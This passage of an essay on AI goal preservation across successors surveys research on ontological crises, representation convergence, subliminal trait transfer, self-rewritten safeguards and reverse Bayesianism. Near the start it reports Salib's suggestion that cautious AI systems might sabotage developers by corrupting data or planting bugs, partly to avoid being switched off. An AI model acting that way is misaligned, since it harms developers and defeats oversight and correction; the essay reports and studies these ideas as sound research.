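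Salib thinks that AI systems could avoid such a race more easily than people. They might show one another their code, or infer one another's plans because they are exact copies, and at first there may be very few of them. The forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* likewise suggests that AI systems may have abilities or incentives to coordinate that people lack. But Salib concedes in a footnote that showing code helps only if the other side can understand it. The AI is hesitating because it cannot interpret goals inside a neural network, so it could not check a rival's promise either.

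People are also rivals, since they would probably continue to develop new models. Salib suggests that cautious AI systems might slow them down by corrupting developers' data or putting bugs in their code. He adds that an AI has its own reason to do this, since developers tend to stop running obsolete models. But the prospect of replacement also weakens his case. An AI that expects its developers to switch it off next year can achieve little alone, so its *v* is small, which lowers its threshold for building a successor.

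### Small modifications

An agent might also improve itself with little threat to its goal, by buying faster processors or running more copies of itself. Salib grants that better hardware is comparatively safe, but points out that an AI might need to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people could notice. But a large increase in speed might change what the system values. A human mind running thousands of times faster, for example, would find the physical world frustratingly slow and might lose interest in it.

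Exact copies pose a different problem. Rewards in training usually depend on what the system itself does, so its goal may refer to itself. For example, an AI may want to bend as much metal as possible itself, rather than have as much metal as possible bent. A copy would then compete with it for the metal.

These objections are weaker than the one about bending and casting. A goal about the amount of diamond in the world does not depend on who makes the diamond, so copies of an agent with that goal would have no reason to compete. Faster hardware might even reduce the need to change ontology, because the agent could keep using a representation that takes more computation.

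Improvements to an agent's world model are harder to classify as safe or risky. Learning can cause an ontological crisis, even though it seems the most harmless kind of improvement, and an agent that stopped learning would soon be ineffective. Refusing to build a successor removes only some of the risk, because the agent could still lose its goal when it learns something new, such as that atoms have nuclei. It could keep a backup of its earlier self, but if its goal had changed, it would no longer want to restore the backup.

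### Agents that do not see the risk

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view to Salib's. It argues that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. It suggests that an AI might design a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. This would make later hand-overs easier to check. The first hand-over would still be risky, because the original AI would have to put into readable form a goal that it could not read in itself.

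Some agents may improve themselves because they have not thought about the danger. Salib replies that to improve itself deliberately, an AI must already know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is nearly all it needs to recognise the risk. He also reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, could explain the argument as it applies to AI systems, but a system that can explain a risk may still not act on it. An AI that would never build a rival might still compress its world model to save computation, without noticing that its goal referred to something the compression removed.

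Salib's definition of self-improvement excludes cases where people use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI, though he calls this possibility a serious danger. Selection could weaken his conclusion further. If most capable systems refuse to improve themselves but a few do not care whether their goals survive, those few will become more capable than the rest, and developers who want faster progress will have a reason to build more systems like them.

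## Evidence from AI systems that train or rewrite AI systems

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. Pu and colleagues describe language-model systems that make lasting changes to their own parameters, memories, tools and workflows. Some also revise the procedure for making later changes. People may still have to approve the changes these systems propose.

Some experiments compare how separately trained models represent the same things. How similar these representations are affects how much a goal would need to be translated when passed from one model to another. Other experiments train one model on another's output, or have a model rewrite a program many times, and check which traits and safeguards remain.

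### Do separately trained models represent the world alike?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs each one represents as similar, because the individual numbers in their lists don't correspond. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

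Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap as one of their measures. They gave a vision model 1,024 images and a language model the captions. For each image, they found the ten images that the vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten captions that the language model placed nearest. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about 1%. The overlap grew as language models improved.

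*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size alone can raise scores of this kind. The problem is worst for global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. With *n* inputs and *d* numbers in each representation, the CKA score of two unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

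To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner, and repeated the whole comparison many times. If τ is the score that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time, and a perfect match scores 1, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, the CKA score had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, and afterwards 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are.

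Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the correction can remove a real trend, because the best match over layers expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the correction did not change the trend's sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

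Shi and colleagues also examined a report that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets, and they attribute this at least partly to the test becoming harder. The ten nearest images out of a million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so two models have to rank much finer differences in the same way. If the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the test set, the overlap stays nearly stable.

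Other results suggest that some of the similarity has little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA similarity of 0.864 among untrained models with random weights, compared with 0.612 among trained models. A common architecture evidently makes models look alike before they have learned anything. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that loosely related concepts clustered reliably in three of four models, but synonyms with different wording did so in only one. This fits better with models having learned which words occur together in similar texts than with their having found the same underlying concepts, though the paper leaves the question open.

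### Translating between models without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of shared structure, through a method that uses it. The paper studies embedding models, which represent a whole passage of text as one list of numbers. Its program, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's. It trains on a million embeddings from each model, but the two sets come from different texts, so it has no examples of the same text embedded by both models.

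The program maps both models' embeddings into a common space and back out again. Its training favours translations that meet four conditions:

- A second network cannot distinguish them from the target model's real embeddings.
- An embedding that enters the common space and returns to its own model comes back nearly unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model and back also returns nearly to its starting point, as in de Blanc's test of his maps.
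- Texts keep the same relations to one another after translation.

Jha and colleagues tested a translation by comparing it with the target model's embeddings of thousands of texts and checking whether the right text was closest. Among five text models, it was closest for 82% to 100% of texts similar to the training data. Results varied much more on other kinds of text.

| Translation | Test texts | Candidates | Average similarity to the right embedding | Right text closest |
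|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | Questions and encyclopaedia answers | 8,192 | 0.83 | 84% |
| GTR to E5 | Tweets | 800 | 0.80 | 53% |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 8,192 | 0.82 | 1% |
| Stella to GTE | Questions and encyclopaedia answers | 8,192 | 0.92 | 100% |
| Stella to GTE | Medical records | 8,192 | 0.91 | 100% |

Stella and GTE both derive from an earlier model called BERT, and on the encyclopaedia texts their embeddings matched perfectly even without translation. GTR and E5 come from different families, so they are a better test. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, found the right text between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs. One translator found the right text about 92% of the time, but this fell to 1% when it was trained on only 10,000 embeddings from one of the two models.

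This is encouraging for a predecessor, which might be able to build a translation map without labelling any examples. But the embedding models all learned from human text and were all trained to place passages with similar meanings close together. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, so it would not cover a successor that learned from new instruments.

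### What a similarity score leaves out

The translations from GTR to E5 show that a similarity score can be misleading. The average similarity was only 0.01 lower for medical records than for encyclopaedia answers, but the share of texts correctly identified was 1% rather than 84%. A translated medical record was still close to the right embedding, but on average more than a thousand other records were closer. A goal that depended on picking out one patient would have failed, and the drop in similarity would have been too small to give much sign of it.

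Neighbour overlap can also hide an error of this kind. Suppose two models place 999 of 1,000 stones identically but give the last one, a diamond made of carbon-14, completely different neighbours. That stone scores zero. In each model it also appears in the neighbour lists of about ten other stones, which lowers the score of each of those twenty stones by a tenth. The total loss is 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3 out of 1,000, so the overlap is still 0.997. An agent planning to make a galaxy of carbon-14 diamond would need to know how the models compare on that one stone, which the average doesn't show.

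A copied goal can fail even when two models have a perfect similarity score. Suppose one model stores a stone's hardness as its first number and its colour as its second, and another stores them in the reverse order. The distances between stones are the same in both, so every measure described above gives a perfect match. But the goal "make the first number as high as possible" would be about hardness in the first model and colour in the second. High similarity is a reason to look for a map that translates between the models, but the predecessor still has to find it.

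*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the scores also depend on which inputs researchers choose. They don't measure what a system does with its representations. Two agents could represent diamonds identically even if one made diamonds and the other burned them. Most of the evidence comes from models that process text or images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence among models that predict the effects of actions, the kind an agent would use to plan.

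### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training a successor on its predecessor's output might be enough to pass on a goal without anyone translating it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that language models can transmit traits to models trained on their output, even when the data seem unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure.

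1. Researchers instruct a copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. They discard any answer that refers to the trait.
4. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers.

The student then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the model. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through code and written reasoning. The transmitted traits included misaligned behaviour, so screening a predecessor's output for harmful content might not stop harmful tendencies from reaching its successor.

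In these experiments, a trait passed only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about models that start with the same weights. A simplified version shows why the starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the shared weights, and suppose that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ, which gave it the weights θ₀ + Δ. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this movement points in the same direction as the teacher's change, take the product of the two:

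Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers and the change concerns owls. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because it has a different J and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides that change. The argument also covers only one small step, while real training takes many.

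Cloud and colleagues showed the same effect with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher learns to recognise digits and has extra outputs that nobody trains for any task. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to copy these extra outputs, yet it acquires the teacher's ability to recognise digits. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a version of this experiment with three extra outputs and random noise in place of images, and considers whether the shared starting weights give the two networks a common coordinate system. If so, the trait passes because the student already represents information in the same way as its teacher, which a successor with a new ontology would not do.

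### How much a shared base matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base helps transfer a great deal but isn't necessary for it. They varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small language models, most with 160 million parameters, and trained many students under different settings. They counted a student as showing transfer if its probability of naming the teacher's animal was higher than that of every control student.

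| Relation between teacher and student | Students showing transfer | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

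The effect between different models is small but unlikely to be due to chance. 5,010 students showed transfer when their starting weights and data order differed from their teacher's, whereas randomly relabelling the runs would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. In a second family of models, 48% of students showed transfer when they shared only the training text with their teacher, compared with 37% when they shared only the starting weights and 37% when they shared neither.

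Tang and colleagues also found that a teacher's behaviour does not fully determine what it passes on. In one experiment, they gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents about how much people love bears. Putting the key statements at the start of each document instead of the end left the teachers' preference about as strong, but their students acquired a much weaker one. A predecessor that measured only its own preferences could therefore misjudge what its successor would inherit.

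Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it comes from LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues have since produced transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

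The finding that transfer depends on context is harder to dismiss. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, with a standard instruction telling the student its name and maker. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal. Without the instruction it did so in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained copy. The student's preference depended so much on the instruction that it is a poor substitute for a goal.

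### Ten generations of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three teacher models to prefer owls and then repeated the number-sequence procedure for ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on the numbers its predecessor had produced. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time. The first generation mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The base model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers.

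The share of answers mentioning owls fell much more sharply in the first step than in later ones, when each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous generation's rate. If every step had reduced the rate as much as the first did, only about 0.3% of the tenth generation's answers would have mentioned owls. Extrapolating from a single hand-over would therefore have badly underestimated how long the trait would last. But the researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

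Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the base model's towards that of the owl-loving teachers. Without the standard instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted towards the teachers' on every question. Adding the same shift to an untreated base model made it mention owls, even without the instruction. A predecessor that only watched what its successor did could therefore miss a disposition that would show up in another context.

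These experiments give some evidence that traits can persist through a chain of systems, but little evidence that goals survive a change of ontology. Every generation in the owl experiment started from the same base model, which already had a concept of owls. The students had to learn which animal to prefer, but they never had to work out what an owl was in unfamiliar terms.

### Safeguards in programs that AI systems rewrite

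Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied safeguards instead of preferences. They had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that must check whether an action is authorised before performing it. The language model that did the editing stayed the same throughout, so the procedure for improving the programs did not change.

In one example, the original program checks whether it has permission before every protected action. A later version saves the result and checks again only when the version number on its access token changes. This requires fewer checks and passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permission, which someone else can revoke without changing that number. After permission is revoked, the later version keeps acting without it, while the original still works correctly because it checks every time.

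Zhang and colleagues introduced such changes partway through 48 histories of repeated editing. In 22 of them, the system kept selecting an unsafe program through 100 rounds, even though its archive contained a correct one, because it ranked programs by scores from before the change. In matched 60-round runs that updated the scores, the original tests found no unsafe programs, but a separate set of tests found three.

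Failures also persisted when the rules did not change, because some systems kept a failed program whenever every proposed replacement failed too. In a test that started from the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations when the editor worked from the failed version, compared with one when it went back to the original. In a larger experiment, systems that fully tested every program before running it finished with correct programs and still saved more than 43% of the service costs, not counting the cost of the tests.

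The saved permission resembles the diamond maximiser's type-6 tokens. An unchanged version number had coincided with having permission in every case the program had handled, but later it stopped doing so. The original program, which looked up its permission each time, behaved more like an agent with an indirect specification. This modestly supports passing on procedures. But people wrote the new rules and tests, so the system never had to decide what "permitted" meant in the changed world. Zhang and colleagues also note that their conclusions assume the tests are correct.

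The survey by Pu and colleagues describes ways repeated updates go wrong besides the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks. In one study, the internal scores a system used to decide whether to accept changes rose while its answers got worse on independent tests. In another, a growing store of saved skills made it harder for a system to find the right one. Harmless training data and accumulated experience can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. The survey finds that evaluations of systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus more on gains in ability than on whether constraints still hold and people can still intervene.

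### An experiment that would change the ontology

None of these experiments changes a system's ontology and then tests what happens to its goal. The embedding models have different representations but no goals to carry over. The student models that prefer owls have the same concept of an owl as their teacher. The world changes for Zhang and colleagues' programs, but the new tests specify the goal.

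An experiment could combine these elements in a simulated world whose designers know what every object is made of. The first agent would learn a single concept of carbon from data in which carbon-12 and carbon-14 never behave differently, and researchers would train it to make diamond. They would have to check that it pursued diamond and not something that usually goes with it, since Salib's chest-opening AI came to collect keys.

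The researchers would then train a successor's world model on data that rewarded a different description, such as one that separated the isotopes and stored each crystal as a single record. To confirm that the ontology had changed, they could show that no simple map translated the old concept of a carbon atom into the new model, even though the new model predicted the world at least as well. They could pass on the goal through an unpaired translator like vec2vec, labelled examples, the predecessor's choices, or an instruction to consult an overseer. They would then measure how much diamond of each kind the successor made.

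Two control groups would help to explain any failure. The first would be successors with new starting weights but the old kind of data, to show how much of the goal is lost just by replacing the network. The second would have the new ontology and be trained directly on the goal, to show whether such a system could pursue it at all. If both controls made diamond and the successor under test did not, the change of ontology would be the likely cause.

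The old goal does not determine the right answer in choices like the one between plan A and plan B, so these choices need different treatment. The researchers could record which plan each method of passing on the goal leads to and how often repeated runs agree. Wide disagreement would suggest that the choice depended on accidents of training. To find out whether errors accumulate, they could also continue for ten generations, building each successor from the one before rather than from a common base.

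The simulation would still make the problem easier than a real handover. Its designers could check the result because they had specified what everything in it was made of, whereas a real successor might discover something that neither its predecessor nor any person had a word for.

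## What a proof of trust across different world models would need

The 2025 tiling theorems cover only agents that share one prior, one utility function and one set of observations. A later stage of Demski's research agenda, which he calls ontology plurality, would drop this restriction. It starts from Andrew Critch's model of a single AI system serving several people who have different beliefs and values. In that model, the people and the system all describe the world in the same terms. Demski thinks a theory that can handle ontological crises would have to explain where an ontology comes from. He describes his two ideas for doing this as murky and speculative. One is to let new stocks enter the market used in logical induction, and the other is to model the structure of that market with linear logic.

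### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction is for reasoners that have to work out the logical consequences of their beliefs, whereas standard probability theory assumes they already know them all. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. The reasoner sets new prices every day while a deductive process adds to a set of trusted statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) suggests thinking of this process as a theorem prover.

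Traders in this market are computer programs that buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

For example, suppose that a certain program always prints an even number, but proving each statement that it does so for a particular input takes a year. If shares in these statements stayed at 50 cents, a trader that noticed the pattern could keep buying them and collect a dollar for each one when its proof arrived. It could limit its losses by never holding many unproven shares at once. A logical inductor has to prevent this, so its prices for new statements of this kind must rise towards a dollar before their proofs arrive.

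### Listing a new stock

The market's formal language is fixed, but even the language of arithmetic can describe any computer program, including one that simulates nuclear physics. Unlike AIXI-atomic, a logical inductor is therefore not confined to models built from classical atoms. But the reasoner still has to identify which parts of the simulation are diamond.

Demski has not said how a new stock would enter the market, but an example shows what the rules would have to settle. Suppose the market sells one share that pays if a certain atom is carbon, at 60 cents, and another that pays if it is silicon, at 40 cents. The reasoner then learns that carbon can be carbon-12 or carbon-14, and lists a share for each. If the carbon share pays, exactly one of the new shares will too, and otherwise neither will. If the new prices did not add up to 60 cents, a trader could make a certain profit by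 buying whichever was cheaper, the carbon share or the new pair, and selling the other. The old price therefore fixes the total of the new prices, but not how to divide it between them.

Linear logic may suit this kind of exchange because using a premise uses it up, as when a buyer spends a dollar, whereas in ordinary logic a premise can be used again. A rule could let a trader give up one carbon share to get one share of each isotope.

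Adding a possibility that the market had ruled out is harder. Suppose the atom might also be germanium. A trader who held one share in carbon and one in silicon was guaranteed a dollar, and now may get nothing. If the deductive process had already included "the atom is carbon or silicon", it would have to withdraw that statement, but a deductive process can only add statements. The carbon and silicon prices must also fall to make room for germanium, and the rule against guaranteed profits does not determine how much each should fall.

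### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists and philosophers study the same question as a problem of growing awareness, in which a person discovers a possibility they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot add the new possibility, because it only rules possibilities out. For example, a reasoner that gives "carbon or silicon" a probability of 1 can never raise the probability of germanium above zero by updating.

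Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If π₀ gives the probabilities before the discovery and π₁ those after it, then for any old events *E* and *F*,

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F).

If germanium gets a probability of 0.2, carbon falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and silicon from 0.4 to 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

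Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that a discovery should not change an agent's preference between two acts that have the same result as each other in every newly discovered case. Suppose one bet yields 2 units of utility if the atom is carbon, and another yields 3 if it is silicon. Before the discovery, both have an expected utility of 1.2, so the agent is indifferent between them. Neither yields anything for germanium, so the agent must remain indifferent afterwards. This requires 2π₁(carbon) = 3π₁(silicon), so the probabilities of carbon and silicon keep their old ratio of 3 to 2.

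The theory does not determine what probability to give germanium. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where a prior comes from either.

Karni and Vierø also prove that the new utility function agrees with the old one on the old consequences. This would be the most valuable part of the theorem for a predecessor, but it follows almost directly from an axiom that assumes the agent's goal survives. Under this axiom, which they call invariant risk preferences, a discovery does not change how an agent ranks lotteries over consequences that appear in both the old description and the new one.

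The axiom also doesn't apply to the two kinds of carbon. Suppose the old consequences are "a tonne of diamond" and "nothing", and the new ones are "a tonne of carbon-12 diamond", "a tonne of carbon-14 diamond" and "nothing". Only "nothing" is on both lists, so the axiom compares "nothing" with itself. In this theory a discovery can add consequences or divide a possible state of the world into several, but it never divides a consequence. The choice between plan A and plan B arose because the new model divided "a tonne of diamond" into two consequences.

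Karni and Vierø (2016) consider agents that expect their awareness to grow, and assign a single utility to all the consequences that the agents cannot yet describe. This could help a predecessor decide how much risk to take in building a successor that may discover something new. But the successor could not use that single utility to work out how to value a particular discovery.

### Mahtani's tenant and coin

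The philosopher Richard Bradley applies reverse Bayesianism to every proposition an agent was already aware of. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, objects with two examples.

In the first, a visitor to a shared flat hears someone singing in the shower. The visitor knows of two residents, the landlord and a tenant called Bob, and gives each a 0.5 probability of being the singer. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" therefore both have a probability of 0.5. The visitor then realizes there might be a second tenant. Bradley's rule requires the two probabilities to stay equal, so the visitor must give zero probability to the second tenant being the singer.

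Mahtani considers a restriction proposed by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, under which two propositions must keep the ratio of their probabilities only if the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the choice between them. The discovery is irrelevant if the new possibility rules out both propositions, or if supposing it true would leave their ratio unchanged. The landlord and Bob must then keep their ratio, but Bob and "a tenant" need not. The visitor can give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the second tenant, which seems reasonable.

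In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and the lion each have a probability of 0.5. The person then learns that some coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. The restricted rule keeps heads and the lion equally likely, so if Stonehenge gets 0.2, they get 0.4 each. Tails then has a probability of 0.6, although the coin is fair. The right answer is to leave heads and tails at 0.5 each and divide the probability of tails between the lion and Stonehenge.

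The two examples have the same starting probabilities and logical structure, but they call for different answers. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right result in both. She attributes the difference to attitudes the agent already had towards the possibility it had not consciously considered. A visitor who barely knew the flat would be only mildly surprised by a second tenant, while a close friend of both residents would be astonished.

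The same difficulty could arise when a predecessor hands over its beliefs. Suppose it thinks an atom is equally likely to be carbon or silicon, with a probability of 0.5 each, and believes that all carbon is stable. The successor then discovers an unstable kind of carbon. If the predecessor based its probabilities on a machine that chooses fairly between the two elements, the successor should keep carbon at 0.5. If it instead treated stable carbon and silicon as the only two candidates, unstable carbon is a third, and the total probability of carbon should rise. The predecessor's probabilities are the same in both cases, so it would also have to pass on its reasons for them.

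Defenders of a formal rule have answered that Mahtani's examples combine two steps. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) proposes that an agent should first revise the set of possibilities it recognises, then extend its probabilities to the new set. On this view, theorists need an account of the first step before they can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. This seems right, and for a successor with a new world model, the first step includes most of the work of ontology identification.

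de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox theory instead. De Canson argues that growing awareness means learning to make finer distinctions, so an agent never has to add a possibility from outside. The reasoner in the germanium example would have started with a category such as "some other element" and later divided it. This avoids having to withdraw a trusted statement, but it does not help the agent decide how much it values what it finds in the category.

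### Discoveries that change the meaning of old evidence

A discovery can also give an agent reason to change the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities. Suppose a stone is equally likely to be diamond or glass, and a tester reads "diamond" for 90% of diamonds and 10% of glass stones. After a "diamond" reading, the agent gives diamond a probability of 0.9. It then realises that testers can be broken, and that a broken one reads "diamond" half the time whatever the stone is. If a fifth of testers are broken, the probability of a "diamond" reading is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 for a diamond and 0.18 for glass. The agent should lower its probability for diamond to 0.82, even though it has made no new observation.

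Steele and Stefánsson's restriction allows for this, because supposing that the tester is broken changes the ratio between diamond and glass. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) splits such a change into two steps, in which the agent first extends its probabilities to the new possibilities and then updates on whatever it learns from the discovery. Reverse Bayesianism holds only if the update has no effect.

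New physics often changes the meaning of old evidence in this way. A successor that learned about neutrons would reinterpret every record of an atom's weight, so it might have good reason to change many of its predecessor's ratios. A theorem that required successors to keep all of their predecessors' ratios would exclude successors that had learned something.

### When a new model replaces the old categories

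A sigma-algebra is the set of events to which an agent can assign probabilities. An agent that distinguishes only carbon from silicon has four events: carbon, silicon, either, and neither. After it divides carbon into two isotopes, it has eight. All the old events are still there, since "carbon" is now the event "carbon-12 or carbon-14". Reverse Bayesianism depends on this because its formula compares the probabilities of *E* and *F* before and after the discovery, so both must exist in the new model.

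A new theory can also replace an old category. In Newton's physics, two distant flashes of light either happen at the same moment or do not, and an agent can assign a probability to their happening at the same moment. In Einstein's physics, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. The agent could substitute "at the same moment for someone at rest in this laboratory", but the formula does not determine which substitute to choose.

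One of Karni and Vierø's examples is the discovery that light from a moving source travels at the usual speed, but this doesn't show that their theory covers such changes. They treat the discovery as a new link between an act (switching on a moving torch) and a consequence (light reaching its target at a certain speed). People could describe both before Einstein but thought the combination impossible. The method works here because it uses a description that the old and new theories share.

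According to *Unforeseen Evidence*, Karni and others have since generalised reverse Bayesianism so that probability ratios need to stay fixed only among the possibilities that the old and new models share. An agent can then discard some old possibilities while adding new ones. If a successor replaces all the old possibilities, the rule has nothing to apply to. Even when the models partly overlap, someone has to decide which possibilities are the same in both.

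Mahtani notes that the general theory has the same problem. If every growth in awareness produced a new set of propositions, reverse Bayesianism would have no content, so its defenders need a way to tell which propositions are the same before and after the change. She also leaves out cases with radically new concepts, where an agent may have had no earlier attitude to draw on. The decision theory of growing awareness therefore covers categories that a successor adds to or refines, but for categories that the successor replaces, it assumes that ontology identification is already solved.

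### Decision problems with more than one vocabulary

Demski wrote in February 2026 that he wants to study ontology changes by letting the sigma-algebra vary between decisions within a single decision problem. He considers this important for trust between people and AI systems. In his framework, a decision problem calls an agent's decision procedure at one or more points, supplies the beliefs it should use at each, and returns an outcome. He thinks theorists should generally judge the procedure only if those beliefs match what actually happens.

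If the beliefs at different points concern different events, the theorist must check each set of beliefs in its own terms. The outcome must therefore contain enough detail to settle both whether the atom was carbon and whether it was carbon-14. A theorist who invents the problem can supply that detail, but a predecessor cannot, because it has no description of the world that includes both its own terms and its successor's.

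Demski acknowledges that an updateless agent's reliance on its original prior seems to be a disadvantage when ontologies can change. *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses the related danger that an agent may commit to a plan early and later discover a consideration that would have changed it. An open-minded agent would instead judge its policy by the prior it would have had if it had known of the new possibility from the start. To work out that prior, the agent needs a rule such as reverse Bayesianism.

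Demski also sketches a way for decisions to serve one purpose without using identical utility functions. The decisions could all refer to the same uncertain quantity, which represents what might matter, but be based on different beliefs about it. For example, a predecessor and its successor might both be unsure whether carbon-14 diamond has value. But the predecessor can share this uncertainty only if its events include carbon-14, or at least some broader question that the successor can recognise as covering it. Demski says he has not worked out the details.

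In a January 2026 report on his project, he hoped that researchers might soon define agency, alignment and corrigibility in ways that allow for changes of ontology from the start. He said most of this hope came from Eisenstat's condensation.

### When one inductor should trust another

In the meantime, Demski has turned to a simpler case. According to *Abram Demski*, the profile of his research stream at the training programme MATS, he now uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent that of AI. He wants to know when one should trust the other. He has given less priority to updateless agents so that he can model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies.

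A track record can justify some of this trust. Suppose the AI market prices a certain kind of statement more accurately than the human market, and human traders can look up its prices with little computation. A trader could then profit by betting on the AI's prices whenever the two markets disagreed, so the human market would have to follow those prices to avoid being exploited. But traders only learn from shares that eventually pay out, so a track record can't justify trusting the AI on whether carbon-14 should count as carbon, which no proof or measurement will settle.

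Demski's post *what comes with cheap math* describes work with Anson Berns that applies results from *Deference Done Better*, a 2021 philosophy paper, to logical inductors. The central condition is total trust. An agent totally trusts an adviser if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

E(X | the adviser's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the agent's own expectation. Suppose the adviser must choose between actions *a* and *b*, and let *X* be the utility of *a* minus the utility of *b*. The adviser chooses *a* when its estimate of *X* is at least 0. By total trust, with *t* = 0, the agent then also expects *a* to be at least as good as *b*. The same argument works with *a* and *b* exchanged, so the agent is content to let the adviser choose. It does not have to predict the choice, as the Vingean principle requires.

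This argument works only if the adviser chooses by the agent's utility function. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that when it doesn't, trusting the adviser's beliefs is no longer equivalent to trusting its decisions. The agent has to weigh the adviser's better knowledge against the difference in their goals. Suppose an agent picks the better of two actions 60% of the time, and an adviser can tell which is better 95% of the time. If the adviser shares the agent's goal with probability *s* and otherwise picks whatever it thinks is worse, it makes the right choice with probability 0.95*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*). The agent should let it choose if *s* is above about 0.61.

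A difference in ontology causes trouble earlier in the argument, because an adviser can estimate *X* only if *X* means something in its model. If *X* is an amount of diamond, the adviser needs some quantity *Y* in its own terms that stands for it. The condition then becomes

E(X | the adviser's estimate of Y is at least t) ≥ t.

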